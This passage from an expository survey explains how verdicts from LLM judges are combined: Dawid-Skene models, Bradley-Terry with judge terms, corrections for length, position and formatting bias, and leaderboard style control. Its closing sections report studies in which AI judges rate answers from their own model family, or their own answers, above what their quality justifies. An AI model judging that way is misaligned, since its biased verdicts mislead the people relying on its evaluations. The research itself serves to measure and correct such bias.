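If good and bad answers aren't equally common, a constant is added to the sum. When 80% of answers are good, the total starts at ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 in favour of "good", before any judge votes. The judges' weights stay the same. A judge's weight also doesn't depend on the size of the panel or the accuracy of its other members, although the judge's influence on the result does.

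The rule needs a definition of "right", which is hard to give for open-ended answers. Shapley and Grofman suggested that, where no choice is objectively correct, the correct one could be whatever a majority of an infinitely large voting population would choose. Under this definition, the weights for AI judges depend on which population the analyst chooses, such as Jha's crowd workers or the experts.

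### Estimating accuracy from agreement

An analyst can measure each judge's accuracy against human labels and weight the judges accordingly, but with few labels the weights can be badly wrong. Without labels, the judges' agreement with one another still gives some information about their accuracy. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) includes a way to mark a true-false exam without an answer key, which approximates each person's score by how often that person agrees with the majority.

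In a small panel, agreement with the majority is a crude measure of a judge's accuracy, partly because each judge helps to form the majority. With accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, the strong judge agrees with the majority 82% of the time and each weak judge 76%, so a gap of 30 percentage points in accuracy produces a gap of only 6 points in agreement.

Agreement between pairs of judges is more informative. Define a judge's skill as twice its accuracy minus 1, so that guessing has a skill of 0 and perfection a skill of 1. If two judges err independently:

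2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = skill of one × skill of the other

In the example, the strong judge agrees with each weak judge 58% of the time, and the weak judges agree with each other 52% of the time. The products of their skills are therefore 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the strong judge's two products and dividing by the third gives 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, the square of its skill. So the strong judge has a skill of 0.8 and an accuracy of 90%, which we found without using any correct labels.

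The method has to assume that most of the judges are better than chance, because the rates of agreement would be the same if every judge reversed its votes. It also assumes that the judges make errors independently. If the two weak judges shared enough errors to agree 80% of the time, the same calculation would estimate their accuracy at 89% and the strong judge's at 60%.

### The Dawid-Skene model

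A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a judge makes one kind of mistake more often than another. Suppose a strict judge passes 60% of good answers and only 5% of bad ones. A pass from this judge multiplies the odds that an answer is good by 12, while a fail divides them by only about 2.4. When judges' verdicts are combined, a pass from this one should therefore count as strong evidence and a fail as weak evidence.

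Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a model for patient records, where doctors could record the same patient's history differently and nobody knew the true response. The model gives each judge a confusion table, which lists the probability of every possible verdict for every possible true label. The table shows both how strict and how accurate the judge is, so the model corrects and weights the judge in one step.

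Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* gives an example that translates easily to grading. Suppose 20% of answers are bad, 80% are good, and three judges vote on one answer.

| Judge | Votes "bad" when the answer is bad | Votes "bad" when the answer is good | Vote on this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Bad |
| B | 65% | 30% | Bad |
| C | 90% | 20% | Good |

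Bayes' rule multiplies the share of answers with each true label by the probability of the three votes given that label:

bad: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

good: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the answer is good is 0.0768 / (0.0768 + 0.00975), or 89%, although two of the three judges voted "bad". This is partly because most answers are good. But even if good and bad answers were equally common, the probability would be 66%, because A and B often reject good answers and C rarely accepts bad ones.

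A judge that votes "bad" on 90% of answers regardless of their quality has no effect on the result. Its vote is equally likely whether the answer is good or bad, so it cancels out. A judge with a strong lean can still be informative if its verdicts change with the quality of the answer.

In practice, nobody knows the tables or the true labels at the start. Expectation-maximisation, or EM, estimates both by alternating between them:

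1. Take the majority vote on each answer as a provisional label.
2. Count how often each judge gives each verdict under each provisional label. These counts give the first confusion tables, along with the shares of good and bad answers.
3. Use the tables and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability that each answer is good.
4. Recount with these probabilities. An answer that is 89% likely to be good counts as 0.89 of a good answer and 0.11 of a bad one.
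5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates stop changing.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) explains that, for two labels, step 3 amounts to adding up one log-likelihood ratio per judge. This works like the log-odds vote, except that a judge's "good" and "bad" votes can have different weights. Dawid and Skene called EM a "slow but sure" way to reach the best-fitting estimates, but those estimates can still be wrong if the model's assumptions are wrong.

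Researchers have adapted the method to AI judges with small changes. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) treats each combination of model and prompt as a separate rater, which makes sense because a prompt can change a judge's verdicts so much. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) adds 0.5 to the counts, a common way to avoid probabilities of exactly zero. Without it, if a judge happened never to pass a bad answer in a small sample, its "pass" could override all the other judges in every later case. The paper also ranks verdicts by their risk of error, using the model's uncertainty about each answer. A verdict on an answer with a 52% chance of being good would rank as riskier than a verdict on one with a 99% chance.

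The model assumes that judges err independently once the true label is fixed, and it uses the same confusion table for easy and hard answers. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, object that the model misses real patterns in ratings, and they add terms for each item's difficulty. Difficulty matters because several judges may get the same hard item wrong, even if none has influenced another.

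Applying one table to every answer also assumes that a judge makes the same errors whichever model wrote the answer. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, call this assumption "constancy". A judge that prefers answers from its own model family violates it, so they exclude each judge's verdicts on models from its own family.

Confusion tables are harder to estimate for scales with many levels, because a table for *K* levels has *K*(*K* − 1) free probabilities: 2 for pass or fail, 20 for a five-point scale and 90 for a ten-point scale. *AGORA* (2026) adds that if true quality varies continuously, a model built on separate classes is wrong, and the tables that best fit the votes may not give the most accurate scores.

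Vossler and colleagues also studied how much an analyst can learn from each judge's overall distribution of scores. When the scale has two levels, these distributions are enough to rank the models under mild assumptions, including constancy. With three or more levels, they generally are not, even with unlimited data. If a model receives mostly 2s on a three-point scale, its answers may be middling, or the judge may avoid the ends of the scale. Dawid-Skene also uses which judges agree on which answers, but this identifies the tables only if the independence assumption holds.

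### Bradley-Terry models with judge terms

For verdicts that compare two answers, the standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each competitor, which may be an answer or the model that wrote it, a score *s*:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*A − *s*B))

A score gap of 0 gives each side a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the stronger side a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The fitting procedure finds the scores that best fit all the wins and losses, so competitors that never met can still be compared through common opponents.

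The basic model has no term for the judge. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) showed that when judges report probabilities instead of wins and losses, fitting the model to all their verdicts gives the same result as averaging their probabilities first and then fitting it. Both methods weight every judge equally.

A judge's severity cancels out when it compares two answers, but a preference for whichever answer comes first does not. Qian and colleagues correct for this preference by asking each judge twice, with the order swapped. If a judge gives A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first, and gives B a 60% chance when B comes first, A's chance in the second order is 40%. The corrected figure is the average of 80% and 40%, which is 60%.

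To allow for differences in reliability, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, multiply the gap between two competitors by a number γ for each judge:

probability that judge *j* prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−γ*j*(*s*A − *s*B))

This number is the judge's discrimination. For a gap of 1, a judge with a γ of 2 prefers the better competitor 88% of the time, and one with a γ of 0.5 does so 62% of the time. As γ approaches 0, the judge's choices approach coin flips. Qian and colleagues use the same structure but divide by a judge-specific number, so a smaller number means a more discriminating judge.

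The weighting follows from how the model fits the scores. At the best fit, the following sum equals zero for each competitor, taken over all its comparisons:

sum of γ*j* × (1 for a win or 0 for a loss − predicted probability of a win) = 0

Each surprising result shifts the scores in proportion to the judge's γ, so a result from a judge with a γ of 2 counts four times as much as an equally surprising one from a judge with a γ of 0.5.

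Giving judges equal votes can still produce the right order if every judge compares every pair equally often. Under this model, each judge favours the better competitor in every pair, so with enough data the better competitor has the higher overall win rate. Weighting then mainly reduces the number of comparisons needed.

The basic model can rank answers in the wrong order when judges see different pairs. Suppose A is better than C by 1 and B is better than C by 0.8, but a judge with a γ of 0.5 compares A with C while one with a γ of 2 compares B with C. A wins 62% of its comparisons and B wins 83%, so the basic model would estimate gaps of 0.5 and 1.6 and rank B above A. As with the strict and lenient judges who scored X and Y, uneven assignment makes a difference between judges look like a difference between answers.

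Ignoring discrimination can also make the results look more certain than they are. Xu and colleagues simulated judges with different values of γ and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the scores. The intervals from the equal-vote model contained the true scores less often as comparisons accumulated, because they narrowed around biased estimates. The intervals from the model with judge terms contained the true scores close to 95% of the time. The simulated judges behaved exactly as that model assumes, so the test doesn't show whether real judges do.

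Crowd-BT, an older alternative, assumes that an unreliable judge sometimes reverses the correct choice. A judge with a 20% reversal rate would reverse choices that often even when one answer is obviously better. The discrimination model instead assumes that a judge makes few errors on obvious pairs and many on close ones. Xu and colleagues argue that this assumption suits LLM judges better because these judges rarely behave like careless or hostile crowd workers.

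The verdicts alone don't determine the scale of the scores. Doubling every score and halving every γ leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, as does adding a constant to every score. Xu and colleagues therefore require the scores to sum to zero and the logarithms of the γ values to sum to zero. A judge's γ is meaningful only relative to those of the other judges on the panel.

A high γ also does not prove that a judge is right. Xu and colleagues warn that γ measures how sharply the judge's choices follow the ranking the model has learned, which may differ from the true one. If most of the panel prefers long answers, the learned ranking partly reflects length, and the judges with the strongest and most consistent preference for length can receive the highest weights.

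## Length, position and style: experiments and leaderboard corrections

An experiment can separate a judge's leaning from a real difference in quality. The researcher shows the judge two versions of an answer that differ only in length, position or formatting, and any consistent preference between them is a leaning.

### How an experiment isolates a leaning

Position is the easiest feature to test. The judge compares answers A and B, then compares them again in the opposite order. If it chooses the answer shown first both times, its verdict depended on the order. The judge's flip rate is the share of pairs on which its verdict changes. Another version of the test shows the judge two copies of the same answer, so the only correct verdict is a tie.

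Length is harder to test because extra words usually bring extra content. *BabelJudge* (2026) avoids this by repeating sentences, which makes an answer longer and strictly worse. Yang and colleagues added the same innocuous filler text to answers. Soumik had a language model expand short answers from 64 words to 178 on average, without adding facts. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built each answer from a fixed number of true and false statements, so its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. They then added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to some answers.

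A judge's response to longer answers depends on the type of padding. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated version in all of Xu and colleagues' pairs with equal content, but it penalised obvious filler. A judge could therefore pass a test that pads answers with repeated sentences and still reward empty elaboration.

Soumik also tested whether judges recognise when extra length is useful. He cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their original length, and the five judges chose the complete version between 88% and 100% of the time. A correction that removed all of a judge's preference for longer answers would also remove this justified preference for complete ones.

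### Why the results on length disagree

Soumik's length score is the share of 50 pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A score of 0 means the judge chose longer and shorter answers equally often, and 1 means it always chose the longer answer. Three judges scored between +0.24 and +0.44.

By contrast, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) recommend in *Reliability without Validity* that people validating judges stop treating length bias as a main concern. They ran 21 judges on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers with human verdicts. For each judge, they calculated the correlation between the difference in the answers' lengths and the verdict. All 21 correlations were below 0.011.

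The choice of judges doesn't explain the conflict, because all five of Soumik's judges are also in the larger audit.

| Judge | Released | Soumik: length score | Norman and colleagues: length correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | −0.04 | 0.003 |
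| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

The two measures capture different things. Soumik's pairs have nearly equal content, so a small bias can decide the verdict. In MT-Bench, one answer is often clearly better, so the same bias changes fewer verdicts. Suppose length adds 0.9 to the log-odds that a judge picks the longer answer. If the two answers are equally good, the longer one wins 71% of the time, which gives a length score of +0.42. If one answer would win 95% of the time at equal length, its chance rises only to 98% when it is longer and falls only to 89% when it is shorter.

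This difference should make the correlation smaller, but probably not this close to zero. With 2,391 comparisons, even a judge with no length preference would typically show a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction by chance. The judges saw the same answers, so their results aren't independent, but 21 values below 0.011 are still surprisingly low.

The low values might result from how the audit handled answer order. Norman and colleagues presented each pair in both orders but don't specify in their definition how they matched lengths to verdicts after a swap. If the recorded lengths stayed in the original order while the answers changed places, a consistent preference for longer answers would count as positive in one order and negative in the other, and the two would cancel however strong the preference was. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell whether this happened.

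*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) used a similar measure and found a much larger correlation between length and verdict, about +0.25. Four judges compared summaries of 200 articles, and the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs in which the judge chose a winner. The models that wrote the summaries then rewrote them to a common target length, with up to 100 attempts per article. The average length gap between winner and loser shrank from 13 or 14 words to about one, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to about 57%.

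That drop doesn't measure bias alone, because a longer summary can cover more of the article, and rewriting it to a target length may remove useful details. But the original correlation shows that length can strongly predict verdicts on some tasks.

The evidence that Claude prefers short answers is weak. A score of −0.12 on 50 pairs is a net difference of six pairs, which could easily be chance if the judge called few ties. The sign also depended on the prompt. Claude's score rose to +0.06 when Soumik told it to reason step by step before choosing, and to +0.14 when the prompt also included a scoring rubric and each pair was judged in both orders. GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and +0.28 under the same two changes. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the model's attempted expansion was shorter than the original, so these pairs weren't clean tests of padding.

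More capable judges tend to be less sensitive to padding. Yang and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. Their measure of the padding effect fell from 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model to about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern across 15 judges. Empty elaboration added 1.78 to the log-odds of winning with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, enough for an elaborated answer to beat an equally good plain one 86% of the time. The effect was 0.98 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.14 for GPT-5.1 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8. It was −0.50 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which favored the plain answers. The Opus 4.8 result comes from one set of 30 answers, so it doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

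None of these judges is among the newest models. Soumik ran his tests between April and June 2025. The newest judges in Norman and colleagues' audit, including GPT-5.4 and MiniMax M2.7, date from March 2026, and Opus 4.8 is slightly newer. The *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) of Arena, a site that ranks models by human votes, shows that Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 were added in September 2026. The trend with capability suggests that these newer models may have smaller length biases, but the experiments didn't test them.

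### Position and formatting

Position bias also varies widely between judges. Norman and colleagues measured it with a score that is zero when neither position has an advantage. Scores ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125, despite being in the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Soumik found almost no position bias in any of his five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, but he tested them on identical answers, which a judge can detect and call a tie. Order may still affect the verdict when real answers differ but are hard to rank. Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited their judges' built-in reasoning, which may have made some judges more sensitive to order.

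A judge can have a high flip rate without favouring one slot. In the audit, Qwen 3 8B flipped its verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs and MiniMax M2.7 on 18.1%. But MiniMax M2.7 had a position score of only 0.020, so its flips went in both directions and largely cancelled out. A position correction can help with Qwen's consistent preference for a slot, but it can do little for MiniMax's instability, which calls for more verdicts or a lower weight.

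Repeating the same question doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge that Norman and colleagues tested, with a reliability of 0.992 across repeated runs on MT-Bench, and it also had the strongest position bias.

Flips become more common when the right answer is harder to find. Llama 3.3 70B's flip rate rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench, a harder set whose answers are objectively right or wrong. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, but it was also one of the most accurate judges on JudgeBench. Yang and colleagues also found that more accurate judges flipped less often on LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons, in many of which the worse answer looks better. The flip rate was 32% for the smallest Qwen3 model and between 11.7% and 14.7% for the MiniMax models. Across the eight judges, accuracy and flip rate had a correlation of −0.957, although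 all the data came from one benchmark.

The usual correction for position bias is to ask the judge in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. Soumik found that this works well only when ties are plausible. In his MT-Bench sample, people called 24% of the comparisons ties, and the correction raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with them from 63.5% to 68.2%. In LLMBar, one answer is always better, and the correction lowered agreement for all five judges by 1.5 to 11 percentage points. Averaging a judge's probabilities over the two orders, as in the Bradley-Terry example, avoids this loss because a strong preference in one order can outweigh a weak one in the other.

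Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's experiments. He gave judges the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold text and lists. On a scale from −1 (always preferred prose) to +1 (always preferred Markdown), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama 3.3 70B +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10. These figures are averages over both positions.

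Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a mistake. Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time. Four of the five judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The gap suggests that these judges overvalue formatting, but two readers are a small sample, and they agreed only 53% of the time.

The judges' formatting preferences also varied by subject. Claude always chose Markdown for mathematics and had no net preference in creative writing. GPT-4o preferred Markdown for mathematics and prose for creative writing. Each result comes from only 20 comparisons, but they suggest that subtracting the same amount for formatting in every subject could correct too little in one and too much in another.

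Combining these judges offsets their length bias better than their formatting bias. Soumik's five length scores average +0.18, because Claude and GPT-4o partly balance the other three. The five formatting scores average +0.53, because all the judges lean the same way. An equal-weight panel of these models would therefore keep most of the preference for Markdown.

### How leaderboards correct for length and style

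AlpacaEval, a leaderboard on which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a reference model, introduced a correction for length in 2024. It fits the judge's verdicts with a regression that includes the difference in length. In simplified form:

log-odds of a win = model's advantage + length effect × length difference

AlpacaEval then recalculates each model's win rate with the length difference set to zero. Suppose a model's advantage is 0.1 and its longer answers contribute another 0.5. Its raw win rate is 65%, and its length-controlled win rate is 52%.

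According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), the correction made the leaderboard harder to manipulate with long answers and brought its ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes. The closer match is useful evidence because the judge's verdicts did not depend on those votes. But it measures agreement with voters' preferences, and voters can favour long answers too.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) enter a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the site, introduced "style control" in August 2024 to separate the effect of presentation from the rest of a model's performance. Style control adds four features to the Bradley-Terry model: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot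 Arena*).

Style control measures the length difference relative to the total:

length difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The formula gives a difference of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens (short pieces of text), but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The gap is 20 tokens in both cases, but it makes the 520-token answer only slightly longer than the other and the 40-token answer twice as long.

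The regression estimates the models' strengths and the style effects together. It can separate them because each model's answers vary in length. If a model wins more often than its strength predicts when its answer is the longer one, and less often when its answer is the shorter one, the regression attributes the pattern to length. The published score uses only the model's strength.

After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models in the 2024 ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. These shifts show how much presentation affected the votes, but Li and colleagues had no independent measure of quality to confirm that the new order was more accurate.

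Arena still maintained its style-controlled ranking in 2026. A staff member updated the published data by hand after andreferretti pointed out, in *Text style control is out of sync*, that the data lacked Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Arena had added in May 2026. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard based on human votes, which controls for length, Markdown and the time an answer takes to load.

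Arena has since used the same method for other biases. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. In May, Arena added a term for each effect to the regression for its text, vision, search and document rankings. It adds a correction when it finds a new bias in the votes, instead of assuming that random assignment or a large number of votes will remove it.

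### When length is part of quality

The main objection to these corrections is that a longer answer may be better because it explains more. Li and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that shows its working on a reasoning problem, which makes its answer longer and may also reduce its mistakes. If a model's longer answers are also its better ones, the style control regression attributes some of their quality to length and subtracts it.

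A 2024 study of AlpacaEval, described in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, supports the objection. It divided a model's win rate into a part that depends on the amount of information in its answers and a part that doesn't depend on length, and concluded that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. The study proposed AdapAlpaca, a variant of AlpacaEval that compares answers of similar length instead of adjusting the scores afterwards.

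Xu and colleagues show that the problem is worse when the goal is to rank individual answers. Suppose a long answer wins as often as an answer that deserves a 7. The long answer may also deserve a 7, or it may deserve a 5.5 and gain 1.5 points from the judge's preference for length.

The zero-point problem from polling also arises with length bias. Xu and colleagues tested 48 sets of real verdicts and found that the comparisons contained no information about how much of an answer's apparent quality was real and how much came from length bias. Using 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

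A standard statistical model still produces an estimate because it starts with an assumption about the likely values of the length effect and the answers' qualities. Xu and colleagues assume that length and quality are unrelated, so their model treats any link between length and winning as bias. Arena's regression has more information because each model has one strength across many answers of different lengths, but it still relies on the assumption that a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones.

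If the same content is written at two lengths, both versions have the same quality, so a judge's preference between them directly shows its length effect. When Xu and colleagues specified in the model which answers shared their content, they could determine the length effect from the verdicts without an assumption about quality. Larger sets of answers made the estimate more precise.

They also tested what happens when the assumption about length is wrong. In the table, higher numbers are better.

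| Test | Measure | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, "Neighbor" pairs | Agreement with human labels | 58% | 86% |
| LLMBar, "Manual" pairs | Agreement with human labels | 63% | 80% |
| LLMBar, natural pairs | Agreement with human labels | 94% | 93% |
| SummEval summaries | Share of the best summaries found | 52% | 43% |
| Nectar chatbot answers | Share of the two best answers found | 58% | 52% |

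On the Neighbor pairs, which LLMBar's designers built to mislead judges, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 40% of the time, while human labellers chose it only 13%, and the correction helped a great deal. On the natural pairs, the judge and the human labellers chose the longer answer about equally often, and the correction changed almost nothing.

The correction made results worse on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores, because people also tended to prefer the longer summaries. It made results worse on Nectar too, but Nectar's reference ranking comes from GPT-4, which rewards detail, so that result doesn't show that people would have preferred the longer answers.

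Xu and colleagues also used different methods in the experiments that succeeded and those that failed. On LLMBar, they fitted the correction to human labels, which let them estimate how much of the judge's preference was justified. On SummEval and Nectar, they assumed that length and quality were unrelated. The results support a correction fitted to labels more than an automatic penalty for length.

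In simulations, the automatic correction began to do more harm than good when the correlation between length and quality exceeded about 0.45, although this turning point ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the setup. Xu and colleagues suggest testing the correction on a small set of trusted comparisons and using it only if the corrected verdicts agree with them at least as well as the raw verdicts do. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this check never wrongly approved the correction in 6,000 trials, but because the trials reused 60 sets of answers, the result is compatible with an error rate of up to 6%. The check is also cautious, approving the correction for only 59% of the sets in which length was unrelated to quality, even with 40 trusted comparisons.

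The gain also depends on the judge. On the answers built from true and false statements, Llama 3.1 8B found 50% of the five best answers without the correction and 82% with it. The correction made no difference for judges such as GPT-5.1 that had already found all five, and it lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's share from 93% to 87%. A simpler method, which removes the part of each score that length predicts, did as well as the full model when all the comparisons were available. Swapping the order of the answers didn't help, because it leaves the preference for length in place.

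Correcting a panel requires a separate length effect for each judge. Xu and colleagues report that combining two judges in a model with one shared effect made the results worse, because the judges' leanings differed. Subtracting an average amount from every verdict would correct Llama too little and Haiku in the wrong direction.

### A re-analysis of MT-Bench

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, tried to correct several biases at once. To estimate the abilities of the models being judged, they combined GPT-4's comparisons and single scores from MT-Bench in one statistical model, with terms for position, length and preference for the judge's own model family.

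The evidence is clearest for a length effect, estimated at +0.163 (95% interval 0.058 to 0.268). For two equally able models, one standard deviation of extra length would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. This is an association in existing answers, so part of it may reflect real differences in quality. Katoch and colleagues interpret it as a preference for length regardless of content, but showing that would require an experiment that holds content fixed.

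The position estimate is harder to trust. The paper reports an effect of −0.165, which would give the first answer about a 46% chance of winning against an equal opponent. It presents this effect as confirmed, but the printed 95% interval, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero and so doesn't support that claim. A missing minus sign is a plausible explanation, because the estimate is far from the middle of the printed interval but would be almost exactly in the middle if the upper limit were −0.076. That interval would also exclude zero.

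A position effect could matter in this dataset because the models didn't appear equally often in each slot. Claude v1 appeared second much more often than first, and Llama 13B did the opposite. If GPT-4 favours the second answer, this imbalance helped Claude and hurt Llama.

Correcting for all the effects changed the order of about one in ten pairs of models. Katoch and colleagues don't show that the new order agrees better with human verdicts, and they acknowledge that the corrected abilities still need validation. In their simulations, the corrected statistical model needed fewer comparisons than simple averages to recover the true ranking, especially when the schedule was uneven. Real verdicts may not follow the statistical model's assumptions as closely as simulated ones do.

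The family effect is the largest of the three, at +0.411, but the paper gives no interval for it. If this estimate is right, an OpenAI model would have a 60% chance of beating an equally able model from another developer. The reported corrections are puzzling because removing a bias in favour of OpenAI's models should lower their estimated abilities, but the paper says that models affiliated with the provider received the largest upward corrections.

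A more basic problem is that GPT-4 was the only LLM judge. If OpenAI's models win more often than others, GPT-4 may favour them or they may be better. GPT-4's single scores don't show which explanation is right, because they can contain the same preference. Telling the two apart requires judges from other developers, human labels, or answers of known quality.

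## Preference for a judge's own model family

A judge shows own-family preference when it favors answers from its own developer's models more than their quality justifies. This is called self-preference when the judge wrote the answer itself. One judge's verdicts alone, such as GPT-4's on MT-Bench, aren't enough to tell whether the judge has either preference or the answers are better. Researchers therefore compare its verdicts with those of judges from other families, with human labels, or with its own verdicts on equally bad answers from other models.

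### Comparing judges on the same answers

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used a crossed design with four families of freely downloadable models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Each family answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge saw answers it had written, so the study measures own-family preference.

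An answer scores 1 if it wins in both orders and 0.5 if the judge reverses its verdict when the order is swapped. A family's support from a judge is its average score over all its comparisons, and 0.5 means the judge has no net preference for or against it.

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Column-wise difference | Row-wise difference |
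|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.076 | +0.160 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | +0.034 | +0.056 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | +0.084 | +0.057 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | +0.076 | −0.004 |

The names of the last two columns come from a grid with a row for each judge and a column for each family's answers. The row-wise difference compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three. By this measure, Qwen's judge looks heavily biased and Yi's looks neutral. The column-wise difference compares different judges' support for the same family's answers. By this measure, Qwen's and Yi's judges favour their own families equally.

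The two measures disagree because the row-wise one includes the quality of the answers. Support has three parts:

support = 0.5 + strength of the family + this judge's leaning towards the family

row-wise difference = 4/3 × (strength + leaning)

column-wise difference = 4/3 × leaning

Averaged over all four judges, Qwen's support is 0.563, so its strength is 0.063. That strength accounts for 0.084 of its row-wise difference, and the leaning accounts for the other 0.076. Yi's strength is −0.060, which lowers its row-wise difference by 0.080 and masks a leaning as large as Qwen's. Across the four families, the row-wise measure correlated at 0.95 with ability as estimated by a Bradley-Terry model.

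The column-wise differences, or lifts, ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and averaged 6.7 (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). In a second run with smaller judges at full numerical precision, the lifts averaged 6.6 points.

Each lift also partly reflects the other judges' preferences. Every judge distributes a fixed amount of support, so a judge that favours its own family must give less to the rest. Llama's answers therefore lose support from the other three judges, which makes the Llama judge's support for them look larger by comparison. If each judge favours only its own family and takes that support equally from the other three, the published lifts imply an own-family preference of about 1 point for Llama's judge and 6 to 7 points for the others.

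The column-wise measure also can't show which judge is right. Qwen's judge may be biased, or it may notice merits in Qwen's answers that the others miss. If all four judges overrated Qwen's answers, the method would count their shared error as strength, which is the zero-point problem again.

Awuni and colleagues checked their result against human labels. Two annotators, who did not know which models had written the answers, agreed on 266 of 400 comparisons, and 248 of these had verdicts from all four judges. Adding the human label to the statistical model changed the own-family effect from 0.370 to 0.382 on the log-odds scale. This check is weaker than it looks because every answer in the sample had one judge from its own family and three from other families. Own-family judging was therefore unrelated to quality by design, and adding a measure of quality could hardly change the estimate.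 A more informative test would check whether a judge's extra votes for its own family agree with the human labels more or less often than its other votes do.

Familiarity may explain much of the preference. The researchers measured the probability each judge assigned to each token in the opening of each answer. On average, judges assigned about twice the probability to text from their own family as to text from other families. Adding this measure to the statistical model reduced the own-family effect by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The reduction doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because whatever makes an answer predictable to a judge may also make it good by that judge's standards.

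A panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the two competitors gave a different outcome from a balanced panel, with one judge per family, in 18.5% of comparisons. Some of those changes come from other differences between judges, especially position bias. A panel made up only of Gemma judges differed from the balanced panel in 58.3% of comparisons, largely because Gemma's judge tended to pick whichever answer came first.

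### Self-preference in newer models

The models in that study date from 2024. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same column-wise comparison to eight newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. All eight answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked the eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. The difference ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

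How often a judge ranks its own answer first is a poor measure of this bias. Claude Opus 5 put its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the other judges also ranked it best overall. Qwen 3.5 122B put its own answer above only 30.2% of the competing answers, yet still ranked it 0.73 positions higher than the other judges did.

An answer can't rank above first place, which limits how much bias ranks can measure. The other judges gave Claude Opus 5 an average rank of about 2.0, so its measured effect of 0.97 positions is close to the largest possible. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers had more room to rise, so we can't conclude from these figures that Opus 5 is less biased.

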